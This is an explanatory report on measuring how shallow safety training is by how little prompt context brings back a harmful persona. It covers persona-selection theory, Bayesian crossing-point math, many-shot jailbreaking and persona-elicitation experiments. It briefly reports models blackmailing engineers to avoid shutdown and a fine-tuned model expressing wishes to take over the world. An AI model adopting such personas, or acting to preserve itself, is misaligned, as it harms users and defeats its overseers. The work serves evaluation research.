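# Using Prompt-Reachable Bad Personas to Measure How Shallow Safety Training Is

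## What does safety training change, and when is the change shallow?

Developers make a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude in two stages. First, they train a neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, including books, news, computer code and forum arguments. The result is a base model, which continues text in the same vein, whether it is a recipe or an insult. In the second stage, post-training, they adjust the same network so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave well. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good replies, train it on judgements about which of two replies is better, and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score.

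After all this training, a model usually behaves like a polite and careful helper. Yet the text in its context, which is everything it reads before it replies, can still make it speak as someone else, sometimes someone cruel or dishonest, without any change to the network. Whether the ease of doing this shows how thoroughly the training worked depends on what the training changed.

### From many speakers to one

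Predicting text well requires keeping track of who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he has secretly wanted for months. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent both what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Over a whole training corpus, a base model learns to write as a huge number of characters, including real people, invented people and science-fiction robots. The paper calls these characters personas. A persona has goals, beliefs and traits, which it makes sense to discuss in the same way as Hamlet's.

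A base model can already act as a crude assistant. Given a document laid out as a dialogue between a user and a character named "Assistant", with a question in the user's part, it will write the Assistant's reply. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 with fourteen earlier conversations placed before the question. All of them showed a helpful Assistant, which made a helpful reply the likely continuation, so the context alone determined the character. In post-training, developers reinforce helpful and accurate replies in the Assistant's part of the dialogue and discourage harmful ones, until the model produces the Assistant they want by default, without the fourteen conversations.

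### The persona selection model

In *The persona selection model*, Marks and his co-authors argue that a post-trained model is still enacting a character, but a more closely specified one. On their account, pre-training produces a probability distribution over personas, which includes rival hypotheses about what the Assistant is like (helpful, rude, manipulative). Each post-training episode pairs a prompt with an approved reply and works as evidence, adding weight to the hypotheses on which the Assistant would have given that reply and taking it from the others. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation continue to affect which Assistant appears. The way to predict the system's behaviour is therefore to ask what the Assistant would do.

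The second part is Bayes's rule in words. For a malicious Assistant against a helpful one it comes to

odds after training = odds before training × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

where each r belongs to one training episode and is the probability that the malicious character gives the approved reply, divided by the probability that the helpful character gives it. If real training works anything like this, the product can become minuscule, but it reaches zero only if there is some approved reply that the malicious character could never have given. An episode in which both characters would answer alike has r = 1 and leaves the odds where they were. So a villain who behaves well under observation comes through training more or less untouched.

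People had noticed this before 2026. Marks and colleagues credit several predecessors, including the pseudonymous writer janus, whose 2022 essay described predictive models as simulators, distinct from the characters they simulate. Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, named after Luigi's evil counterpart in Nintendo's games, argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback cannot eliminate a bad character who is pretending to be a good one, because the pretender also gives the approved answers. Nardo also made the stronger claim that training a model towards a trait makes the opposite trait *easier* to bring out, because specifying a character takes a lot of work, but specifying its opposite then takes only a few changes of sign. The support for this was mostly argument, plus transcripts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot turning rude and staying that way. A later reference entry,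 *Waluigi Effect*, keeps a milder version, that a prompt can easily flip a model into an opposite personality. The milder version is enough to raise the question of how shallow safety training is.

The best evidence for the persona selection model comes from training that generalises in unexpected ways. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code for simple programming tasks, and it began to express wishes to harm humans or take over the world. Another model, trained on archaic bird names, answered unrelated questions as if it lived in the nineteenth century, even saying that the United States had 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of person would produce the training data. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a customer's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more likely. Training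 on the same code doesn't have this effect if the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, because writing it is then just following instructions.

One could object that the persona explanation was made after the fact. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so if the model had merely become careless, personas could have explained that too. This objection has some force against the first result, but much less against the bird-name result, and less still against the experiment that kept the code the same and changed only the request.

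In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models play 275 characters and recorded their internal activations. The main direction of variation ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters to reviewers and consultants, with the default Assistant close to the consultants' end. Nearly the same directions were present in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, before any post-training. They interpret this to mean that post-training steers a model towards one region of an existing space of personas but "only loosely tethers" it there. However, they fed the base model text that the trained model had written, so the finding shows what a base model represents as it reads, not necessarily what it would write unprompted. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that a simple classifier reads emotion from the activations of base models as accurately as from those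 of their trained versions.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, raises doubts about whether this account fully explains a model's behaviour and whether it will stay true as developers do more post-training. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on the first question without choosing one. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulator and every goal belongs to some character. On the "masked shoggoth" view, named after an alien monster, the network has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. The "router" view falls between these, with a simple learned mechanism that switches between personas to serve an end that none of them has, such as keeping the user engaged.

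Some of their observations do not fit well with the idea that training only selects among personas the base model already had, and they matter for anyone who wants to measure what training removed. In one test, the user offers two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours and one that is plainly harmful, and says a coin toss will decide between them. The text stops just before the user reports the result, so the model has to continue the user's turn rather than the Assistant's. In the example they print, the model continued with the outcome that assigns the favoured task 88% of the time and with the other 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, the trained model leaned the same way, while its base model typically gave each outcome about even chances. Trained Claude models are also extremely resistant to continuing certain very dangerous texts that are not dialogues. And although the great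 majority of a model's internal features carry over from the base model (one study put the new ones below 1%), the new ones are often related to refusal.

Marks and colleagues conclude that a trained model is no longer purely a predictor of text. Safety training may therefore do something besides reweighting characters. It may make certain content less likely whichever character is speaking, or it may add a refusal that applies to every character but leaves the characters themselves unchanged.

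### Four things "shallow" can mean

Critics often call safety training shallow, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

Some use "shallow" to mean that training made a bad persona less likely without removing it. The persona no longer appears by default, but a modest amount of the right context will bring it back. This meaning fits the persona selection model and the loose tether described by Lu and colleagues.

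Others call safety training shallow when it changes little beyond the first words of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) define "shallow safety alignment" as a trained model differing from its base model mainly over the first few tokens (words or pieces of words), just enough to open with a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models this way. The definition refers to positions in a reply and doesn't mention personas.

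Safety training can also be shallow in the sense that it changes behaviour only in contexts that resemble the training data. Anthropic had found that models from several companies would blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, training on similar scenarios suppresses the blackmail but leaves misalignment on separate audits as high as before, so the original test no longer works as a warning sign. Harmful training can have similarly narrow effects. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents depicting misaligned AI before its post-training. The model got worse on tests close to those documents, but the effect tended to vanish after post-training for reasoning and did not carry over to more realistic chat and agent tests. Documents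 depicting well-behaved AI also made little difference on those realistic tests.

Lastly, shallow can mean that a little further training undoes the safety training, which is called fine-tuning reversal. Qi and colleagues think reversal takes so little training partly because the changes from safety training are confined to the first words of a response. This is a hypothesis, and a model could have either property without the other.

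Safety training can be deep in the first-words sense and still leave a bad persona reachable through prompting, as an invented case shows. Suppose a company wants to rid its model of Corvin, a cheerful swindler who helps people cheat their elderly relatives. Its training data includes many replies that begin by going along with a fraud, stop after a sentence and refuse. When testers start the model's reply in Corvin's voice, the model breaks off and refuses, so the training is deep in the first-words sense. The testers then fill the prompt with sample answers by Corvin on everyday money matters and add a question about a grandmother's pension. This time the model answers as Corvin, in full and with relish. The training taught it to recover from a bad start but did much less to stop it from adopting the persona after a long run of evidence that Corvin is speaking. A report that called this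 model "deeply aligned" because of the first test would badly mislead readers about whether a prompt can still bring out Corvin.

### The proposal

This report examines the proposal that if arbitrary context easily restores a bad persona, then training did little to remove it. The quantity to measure is reachability, meaning how little context of a given kind is needed to bring out a given persona at a given rate. Reachability has no established benchmark, and the relevant evidence comes mostly from experiments run for other reasons.

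The persona selection model supplies the rationale for this measurement. If training episodes and prompt text are both evidence about who the Assistant is, they shift the same odds, so the amount of context needed to overturn the training indicates how much the training contributed. Marks and colleagues already explain one kind of attack this way. When a prompt filled with examples of an Assistant complying with harmful requests gets a model to comply too, they say the examples provided overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. If training and context don't act on the same odds, for instance because refusal is a separate mechanism, the measurement loses most of its meaning.

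The word "arbitrary" matters in the proposal because some prompts that elicit harmful behavior are poor evidence about whether a persona survived training. For example, automated search can find near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that such strings give the model any information about the Assistant's character. They suspect the strings trigger a bug in the network that garbles its portrayal of the Assistant, and compare this to getting a story's author drunk. The more interesting case is a persona that comes back under many ordinary kinds of context, such as a description, a set of sample answers or a long conversation.

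Of the four meanings of "shallow", reachability is most directly relevant to the one in which training makes a persona less likely but doesn't remove it. Testers still need to compare the trained model with the base model, because a character that the base model hardly ever produced will take a lot of context to reach regardless of what the training did. Researchers also dispute whether an easily reached persona shows that training failed, since a well-behaved model might play a villain on request. Reachability can help show whether a change is narrow if testers compare contexts that resemble the training data with contexts that don't, though a single averaged score would hide the difference. It does not isolate a change confined to the first words of a reply, because ordinary context comes before the reply, and testers would have to write the reply's opening themselves to see such a change.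 Nor does it directly measure how easily fine-tuning can reverse the training, because fine-tuning alters the network and prompting does not. Only experiments that try both on the same models can tell whether training is easier to undo when personas are easier to reach.

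## How can the ease of reaching a persona be turned into a number?

Suppose the base model answers an ordinary question about money as Corvin, the swindler, one time in a hundred, and safety training reduces this to one time in ten thousand. A tester then puts sample answers by Corvin before the question. If the model behaves like a mixture of two characters, Bayes's rule gives the number of samples needed for it to answer as Corvin half the time, but the rule also gives several reasons not to take that number at face value.

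### Prior odds plus evidence

In a mixture, an ill-behaved component writes the text with probability p, and a well-behaved component writes it with probability 1 − p. Each component is a full distribution over texts, so each assigns some probability to the context x that the model has just read. Call these probabilities P_bad(x) and P_good(x). By Bayes's rule,

odds of the bad persona after x = p / (1 − p) × P_bad(x) / P_good(x)

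and taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds after x = log prior odds + log [ P_bad(x) / P_good(x) ]

The last term is the evidence in the context. It is positive when the bad character was more likely than the good one to produce that context. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, −4.6 to about 1%, and +4.6 to about 99%.

Now let the context consist of N sample answers. If each component writes its answers independently of one another, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add up. Writing L for the log prior odds and E for the average evidence per example,

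log-odds after N examples = L + E × N

The crossing point is the N at which this sum reaches zero, which is −L / E.

If E is 1.5, Corvin is about four and a half times as likely as the Assistant to give each of the sample answers. If L is −4.6 before training, the crossing point is about 3. If training lowers L to −9.2, Corvin becomes a hundred times rarer and the crossing point rises to about 6, so the tester needs three more examples. Another hundredfold reduction would add only three more.

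Sample answers are rarely independent, though. Someone who has read nine of Corvin's tips on cheating relatives learns little from the tenth. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sum of prior odds and evidence, but the evidence grows as N raised to a power c below one, because earlier measurements on language models had found diminishing returns of this kind. The crossing point then becomes (−L / E) raised to the power 1/c. This formula closely predicts the crossing points of several small models.

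With c at one half, the evidence from N examples is 1.5 times the square root of N. The crossing point is then about 9 before training and about 38 after it. So after the same hundredfold cut in Corvin's odds, a tester needs 3 extra examples if evidence grows in proportion to N and 28 if it grows with the square root. Raw counts are therefore not comparable across models, because someone who saw only the counts would conclude that the square-root model had received far more thorough training. The shift in log-odds is 4.6 in both cases and would be a fairer unit, but calculating it requires knowing how evidence accumulates in each model.

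### What one threshold cannot separate

Even when each example adds the same amount of evidence, the crossing point depends only on the ratio of L to E. A model with log prior odds of −9.2 and evidence of 1.5 per example crosses at about 6 examples, and so does a model with log prior odds of −4.6 and evidence of 0.75 per example. Training may have made Corvin rare in the first model, while the second may never have had any safety training and may just be slow to pick up a character from examples.

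Counting examples can also miss the effect of training. E measures how much more likely Corvin is than the Assistant to write a given line. If training makes the Assistant much less likely to write such lines, E rises, and each one that appears in the context is stronger evidence for Corvin. If E doubles to 3 while Corvin's prior falls from 1% to 0.01%, the crossing point stays at about 3, and a tester who counted examples would report that training did nothing.

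Separating L from E requires the whole curve. When the curve is plotted in log-odds, its height at zero examples is L and its steepness reflects E. L is hard to measure by collecting answers, since a tester would need about ten thousand of them to expect a single one from the trained model's Corvin. Bigelow and colleagues avoid this problem by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given statement is something the model would say, and reading the probability of each answer directly from the model's output. *I am large, I contain multitudes* extends the idea to free text by taking answers already written by a well-behaved and a misaligned persona and measuring how a context changes the log-probability the model gives to each set. This score changes long before the first bad answer appears. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every developer provides, and a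 small rise in the probability of a bad answer may never affect users.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fit a curve with separate terms for the prior probability of each behaviour, the probability of an example under each behaviour, and a coefficient K for how efficiently the model learns from examples. In log-odds their formula comes to

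log prior odds + K × N × log (probability of an example under the bad behaviour / its probability under the alternative)

so E is itself a product of two things. One is how different the two characters are, and the other is how much the model gets out of an example. Safety training might change either of them, or neither. Arora and colleagues are careful about how far to trust these terms. Curves with no Bayesian reasoning behind them fit the data about as well, and they do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. A good fit therefore doesn't establish that the fitted "prior" corresponds to anything inside the model.

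### A proof that the prompt exists

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn the two-component picture into a theorem. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as agreeableness, and measure a model by the average score of the next sentence it writes.

They assume that the ill-behaved component has some weight α in the unprompted model, which can be tiny but not zero. They also assume that it stays ill-behaved after any prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. Finally, they assume that the two components are distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence the ill-behaved component writes adds, on average, more than β to the log of P_bad / P_good, however much text has come before. β has the same role as E, but for sentences instead of examples.

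Under these assumptions, for any positive ε there is a prompt of

[ log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ] / β

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. In other words, it behaves almost exactly as badly as its bad component.

The proof first shows that, for any prompt s, the model's average score differs from the bad component's by at most 2 × (1 − α)/α × P_good(s)/P_bad(s). A prompt that is far more probable under the bad component therefore makes the whole model behave like that component. Wolf and colleagues then look for such a prompt among texts the bad component would write. For texts of n sentences, the average of log(P_bad(s)/P_good(s)) is above βn, so at least one text has a log ratio above βn. If n is large enough, P_good(s)/P_bad(s) for that text falls below αε/4, which completes the proof.

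For Corvin, with β at 1.5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives about 5.5 sentences before training and 8.6 after. These lengths exceed the crossing points because they bring the model almost entirely under Corvin's control instead of halfway, but the hundredfold cut in weight still adds only about three sentences. The length grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so only a weight of exactly zero rules a persona out. A related theorem shows that generating n replies and showing the user the best-behaved one adds log(n)/β to the prompt length, so choosing the best of a hundred replies adds as much length as making the bad component a hundred times rarer. A tester who wants to measure training should therefore test the bare model, since a filter in the finished product can produce the same improvement.

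The theorem's mixture assumption always holds, because any distribution over texts can be written as a mixture. Distinguishability is a stronger assumption, but Wolf and colleagues show that a considerably weaker version is enough. The gap per sentence can shrink in proportion to n^(−η) as the prompt grows, with η below 1, and the total evidence will still rise without limit. With η at one half, the total grows as the square root of the length, as in the second version of Corvin's example. The theorem fails if the evidence levels off below what the prior requires. It also fails if safety training has added a refusal that applies whichever character is speaking, because then no component stays ill-behaved after every prompt.

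The theorem guarantees only that some sufficiently long prompt will elicit the bad persona. We can't infer from this that the persona is easy to reach, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows roughly 10^450 different prompts of a hundred tokens. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* that the theorem gives no method for finding such a prompt. The proof draws its prompt from the bad component, which requires already having access to the bad persona.

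This criticism is a little hard on Wolf and colleagues, who prove more than existence. In an appendix they show that *most* sufficiently long texts by the bad component would work, provided their log ratios don't vary too much. By their estimates for one behaviour, about five sentences would be enough in nine draws out of ten. They also tested the idea by fine-tuning a copy of Meta's safety-trained Llama 2 13B chat on disagreeable statements, as a stand-in for the bad component. They then gave text written by the copy to the original model and classified its replies by hand. They estimated log(1/α)/β at about 3 sentences from how the two models' predictions converged, and the original model's replies turned bad at a similar length. This experiment is more useful than the theorem for studying reachability, because it used text that a disagreeable character might plausibly write, and several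 different samples of it worked.

Wolf and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base version of Llama 2 13B. The base model began giving bad replies after a single sentence, whereas the chat model gave only good replies at that length and then worsened more abruptly. The estimated β was between 1 and 2 for the base model, about a fifth of the chat model's. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinguishable, a combination that can hide the effect of training if one only counts examples. The comparison isn't clean, because they separated the sentences differently for the two models and the separators made a large difference. The chat model stayed well behaved when disagreeable statements followed one another on new lines, but behaved badly when similar statements were formatted as turns of a conversation. A mixture with a fixed prior doesn't predict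 this unless the layout itself counts as evidence about who is speaking, in which case a crossing point holds only for the layout in which it was measured.

### Candidate scores

Researchers already use the crossing point. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, put harmless biographical facts about Hitler into the context of Llama 3.3 70B and found that the model identified itself as Hitler in half of its answers after about six facts. Kim, Berczi and Ududec report crossing points of 3 to 10 facts across nine personas and thirteen models. The crossing point is easy to understand but ambiguous. If each fact adds 1.5 to the natural log odds, the gap between 3 and 10 facts could reflect a more than ten-thousandfold difference in prior odds. The same gap could also occur with equal prior odds if one set of facts were three times as telling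 as the other.

Sometimes the curve never crosses 50%. A persona may level off at 30% of answers however many examples the prompt contains, and the result is then recorded as "not reached by 32 examples", which is hard to average with the rest. A curve can also cross 50% more than once if it falls again after rising. Miehling and colleagues found that adding more persona statements sometimes made a model express the persona less. They suggest that this may be a side effect of defences against prompts filled with many examples.

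A success rate avoids these difficulties. The tester fixes a set of contexts, runs all of them and reports the share that bring out the persona. Any kind of context will do, including descriptions and long conversations that have no natural count of examples. The weakness is that the result depends on how demanding the set is. These are Corvin's rates from the first version of the example, with 1.5 of evidence per sample answer:

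| Sample answers in the prompt | Corvin's share before training | Corvin's share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 48% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 95% | 15% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 94% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

The same training appears to cut the success rate by eighty percentage points when the prompt contains five sample answers, but to have almost no effect when it contains one or ten. Two laboratories that chose different prompts could therefore publish opposite findings about this model and both be correct. The obvious remedy is to test several context lengths and publish all the results, which more or less amounts to measuring the curve.

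The steerability indices of Miehling and colleagues correct for where a model starts. (They call any shift produced by prompting "steering", whereas elsewhere in this report the word means a change to a model's internal activations.) Their benchmark covers 32 persona dimensions, among them agreeableness, narcissism and the belief that ends justify means. For each, they put k statements typical of the persona into the model's instructions, presented as principles by which it abides. They then ask yes-or-no questions about other statements from the same persona, and summarise the answers as a distribution between 0 (never fits the persona) and 1 (always fits). The index is

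[ distance from baseline to extreme − distance from prompted model to extreme ] / distance between the two extremes

where the extreme is a model that always answers as the persona would, or for steering the other way, one that never does. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one has to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other. If each distribution sits at a single point, the index for steering towards a persona reduces to the change in the share of matching answers. A model that goes from 5% to 45% gets 0.40.

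With a single statement, Llama 3 8B moved by 0.22 on average towards a persona and by 0.56 away from it. IBM's Granite 7B moved by 0.05 and 0.16. Testing only one direction would therefore give a misleading idea of how easily prompts move a model. The asymmetry comes partly from the baselines, which are often far from neutral. The index subtracts the baseline but divides by the full range instead of the room left to move, so a model that already gives 90% of a villain's answers can gain at most 0.10 and would look very hard to steer towards villainy.

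Miehling and colleagues want people with different values to be able to shape models to their own views, so they treat a high index as desirable. Someone testing safety training would want a low index for harmful personas. A benchmark can serve both aims if it reports harmful and harmless personas separately, but an average over all 32 dimensions would serve neither. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that a model's yes-or-no answers may not reliably predict what it does when it writes freely. Because their method presents the statements as principles, a high index may also partly measure obedience to instructions.

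### Which contexts?

All three scores depend on which contexts the tester tries, and people who call a persona "easy to reach" often have different contexts in mind.

The worst-case score is the length of the shortest context of any kind that brings out the persona. Wolf and colleagues' theorem gives an upper bound on this length. The score matters for security because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. Its drawback as a measure of training is that nobody can search all prompts. Any published figure is therefore the shortest found so far, and it will fall as search methods improve even if the model stays the same. The search may also find a gibberish string that disrupts the model without containing any information about who is speaking.

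An average-case score needs a population of contexts to sample from. Bigelow and colleagues drew 100 random sequences of sample answers for every length they tested and averaged over them. This is more stable and closer to the idea of arbitrary context, but testers have to report the population along with the score. Others can repeat a measurement described as "six biographical facts, drawn at random from a list", but not one described only as "six examples". Testers also can't compare counts across kinds of context, because two sentences of description and two sample answers are about the same length but may differ enormously in how much evidence of the persona they give. *Personascope*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, finds that on models that take on personas readily, a two-sentence description in the instructions produces a persona at least as deep as fine-tuning does.

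Naturally occurring context is what users type when nobody is trying to elicit a bad persona. It is the most relevant context for studying the loose tether that Lu and colleagues describe, but also the hardest to sample. Real conversations can be long, whereas researchers usually test personas in a single short exchange. For this reason, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues built dialogues of more than a hundred rounds in *Persistent Personas?*. In a conversation, unlike a prepared prompt, the model also writes half the text. Wolf and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for this case, in which the user needs more text to elicit bad behavior the more the model has written, because each well-behaved reply is evidence for the well-behaved component. By the same reasoning, one bad reply should make the next more likely.

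The other obstacle is that sampling natural contexts can hardly rule out a rare bad persona, though it can reveal one. If the persona doesn't appear in any of 10,000 sampled conversations, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows a rate of about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day could see 3,000 cases daily.

These measures may rank two models in opposite orders. One model might adopt the persona only in response to a single peculiar prompt, while another might have no such weak spot but adopt the persona whenever a conversation turns gloomy. Most people would say that training had done less to remove the persona from the second model, but it would get the better worst-case score.

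### The base model and a harmless persona

Comparing a crossing point with the base model's can change what we conclude from it. If the base model gives a persona one chance in a million, its log prior odds are −13.8. If each example adds 1.5 to the log odds, the persona takes about nine examples to reach even without safety training, which is more than Corvin takes after training.

Running the same contexts on the base model is difficult because it has not learned to answer questions in a chat. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, its replies were often irrelevant rather than good or bad, so the researchers had to count bad replies for the base model, though they had counted good ones for the chat model. A better comparison would be a version of the model trained to follow instructions but not trained against harm, though developers seldom release one.

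The measurement needs a harmless persona for comparison because safety training isn't the only thing that affects how fast a model takes on a persona. Bigelow and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B matched harmful personas after only a few examples, while smaller models often needed more. Miehling and colleagues also found more advanced models easier to steer, and they think these models infer the intended behavior from fewer statements. A raw count of examples would therefore make the more capable model's safety training look shallower. If that model also needs proportionately fewer examples to take on a harmless persona, the difference probably comes from how it learns from context.

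The same control also detects an effect in the opposite direction. Post-training pulls a model towards the Assistant and away from other characters in general, whether or not they are villains. Suppose that Corvin and a Victorian beekeeper both have a prior of 1% in the base model, and that training reduces the beekeeper's to 0.1%. The beekeeper's log-odds have fallen by 2.3 and Corvin's by 4.6. Half of Corvin's drop would then have happened to any eccentric character, and only the remaining 2.3 would relate to harm.

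For the subtraction to mean much, the harmless character should be about as rare in the base model as the harmful one and about as easy to recognise from an example. Bigelow and colleagues tested harmless traits, including interests in science and music, but chose them because models already tend to express them, so they wouldn't serve as matched controls. The model must also have learned the harmless character in training. Berczi and colleagues found that up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced essentially no change of persona. They suspect that such facts aren't associated with any well-known character. A tester who used one of these sets as the harmless control would wrongly conclude that the model adopts harmful personas especially easily.

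Any long or odd prompt may change a model's answers, so testers need control prompts to avoid mistaking a general disturbance for a particular persona. In experiments with historical figures, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) replaced the facts about a figure with neutral questions and answers of the same length in one test, and with 32 facts drawn at random from fourteen other figures in another. The mixed facts produced part of the effect under study, but significantly less than facts about a single person did. *I am large, I contain multitudes* subtracts the effect of random answers for the same reason.

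Testing one harmful persona is not enough either. In Berczi and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 resisted the Hitler persona better than Llama 3.3 70B did, but it was worse at resisting the killer robot from the film *The Terminator*. After a single example, GPT-4.1 answered as the evil version of the robot about 44% of the time, while Llama did so only about 30% of the time after 32 examples.

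## What do many-example experiments show safety training to have changed?

A tester can add examples to a prompt a few at a time, from none to a hundred or more, plot how a persona's behaviour changes, and compare the shape of the curve before and after training. Anil et al. (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that unwanted behaviour returns predictably as examples accumulate, following a power law up to hundreds of examples. This return doesn't show what training had done to the behaviour, so later researchers fitted equations to such curves to find out.

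Safety training might lower the start of the curve, making the persona rarer before the model has read any examples. It might slow the rise, so that each example adds less to the log-odds. It might also lower the ceiling, which is how frequent the persona's answers are once more examples stop increasing them.

For Corvin, the invented swindler, cutting only the prior odds, by a factor of 100, moves the crossing point from about 3 examples to about 6. If training instead cuts only the evidence per example, from 1.5 to 0.3, the crossing point moves to about 15, and if training does both, it moves to about 31. With a ceiling of 40%, Corvin never crosses.

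A lower start with an unchanged rise would be the clearest sign of shallow training. The model would be less likely to answer as Corvin at first, but it could still identify him from his answers as readily as before and write more of them. A slower rise is harder to interpret. The model may have lost some of its ability to identify or imitate Corvin, or it may have learned to give less weight to prompts with many examples, in which case a different kind of context could still elicit him.

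### Models with a known prior

Arora and colleagues first tested their curve on small networks trained on synthetic data. They generated the data from five hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unseen states and emit a symbol at each step. Each process had its own statistical patterns, somewhat as a persona does, though the symbols had no meaning. The researchers trained networks of 8 to 114 million parameters on an equal mixture of data from the five processes. They then showed each network examples from one process and recorded the probability the network assigned to the correct next symbol as the examples accumulated.

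The sources were mixed equally, so the fitted prior for each should have been about one fifth, and it roughly was. The learning-efficiency coefficient K also rose with example length, as it should. Nobody can run this check on a commercial chatbot, because its true prior is unknown.

To imitate safety training, Arora and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on text from just one source, using from 1% to 100% of the amount of data in five passes of pre-training. Beyond a certain amount, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured source, and larger networks needed more data for this to happen. Smaller amounts changed the prior a great deal but left the networks' knowledge of the other four sources mostly intact, so examples could still make the networks return to those sources. With larger amounts, this knowledge faded too. In this setting, the same training method can therefore be shallow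 or deep, depending on how much training is done.

The fitted numbers are less reliable after heavier fine-tuning, where the result is most interesting. For most of the networks, the curve's error, measured as the typical miss divided by the average value, rose from about 0.03 after the lightest fine-tuning to about 0.11 after the heaviest. The non-Bayesian curves did no better.

Preference training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) had a different effect. DPO takes pairs of texts and trains a model to raise the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one. With doses a tenth as large as those for fine-tuning, it changed how well the networks predicted all five sources, and it also lowered the probability of the favoured source's own symbols. This is a known side effect of DPO, which rewards only the gap between the two texts, so both can become less likely as long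 as the rejected one falls further. DPO changed more of what the networks had learned, but some of that change was damage. It also made every type of curve fit worse, so these experiments are weak evidence that preference training removes a bad persona more cleanly than fine-tuning does.

### From toy networks to chat models

Arora and colleagues then tested seven chat models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Three of the six datasets contained questions about whether the model would make a given statement, with answers that fitted or opposed a Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic personality. A fourth paired harmful requests with compliant answers, and the other two tested common sense and logic. For each model and dataset, the researchers built 50 prompts that filled the context window and recorded the probability the model gave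 the relevant answer after each example.

The Bayesian curve's overall average error was 0.163. Three curves without a Bayesian derivation had average errors of 0.160, 0.164 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian curve had one success on the synthetic data, where it predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5% more accurately than the others did. Given the first 10%, it was slightly less accurate than a plain power law.

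The average combines very different errors from different datasets. On the personality questions, the error of the Bayesian curve was between 0.01 and 0.11. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama it stayed at or below 0.02, so at least for yes-or-no answers, the regular shape isn't limited to small models. On harmful requests the error ranged from 0.19 to 1.21, and an error above 1 means that the typical miss was larger than the average probability the curve was meant to predict. Someone using the equation to predict when a model would start answering dangerous questions could be badly wrong.

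All seven models had already been post-trained, so the only direct test of what training changed is a comparison between Llama 3.1 8B and its base model. The trained model had a lower fitted prior on all four unsafe behaviours. With enough examples, though, its fitted belief that the examples showed the unsafe behaviour rose until it saturated, as in the base model. Arora and colleagues conclude that training reduced the prior probability of harmful behaviour but not how easily the model could learn it from context. They suggest that developers may use too little compute for post-training, relative to pre-training, to change more than the prior.

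This is the best direct evidence in the literature for a lower start with an unchanged rise. But the other parameters they fitted, which they list in an appendix, did not stay the same:

| Behaviour in the examples | K, base model | K, trained model | Ceiling, base model | Ceiling, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (or its opposite) | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism (or its opposite) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
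| Psychopathy (or its opposite) | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Judging common-sense claims | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Logic questions | 0.03 | 1.54 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The ceiling is the probability that the model gives the matching answer once it has fully identified the behaviour shown in the examples. On the personality questions, the base model's ceiling is only a little above 50%, whereas the trained model's is close to 100%. The trained model therefore imitates a psychopath far better than the base model does, probably because it has learned to answer questions in the expected form.

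K is lower in the trained model for all three personalities, but this alone doesn't show a slower rise, because the evidence per example also depends on how different the two behaviours are. If a psychopath and a non-psychopath give mirror-image answers, the ceilings in the table imply evidence of roughly 0.08 per example for the base model and at least 0.27 for the trained one. By this rough calculation, the rise became more than three times as steep. This fits Wolf and colleagues' conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to recognise. The steeper rise doesn't count against the training being shallow, since it means the persona returns faster from its lower start.

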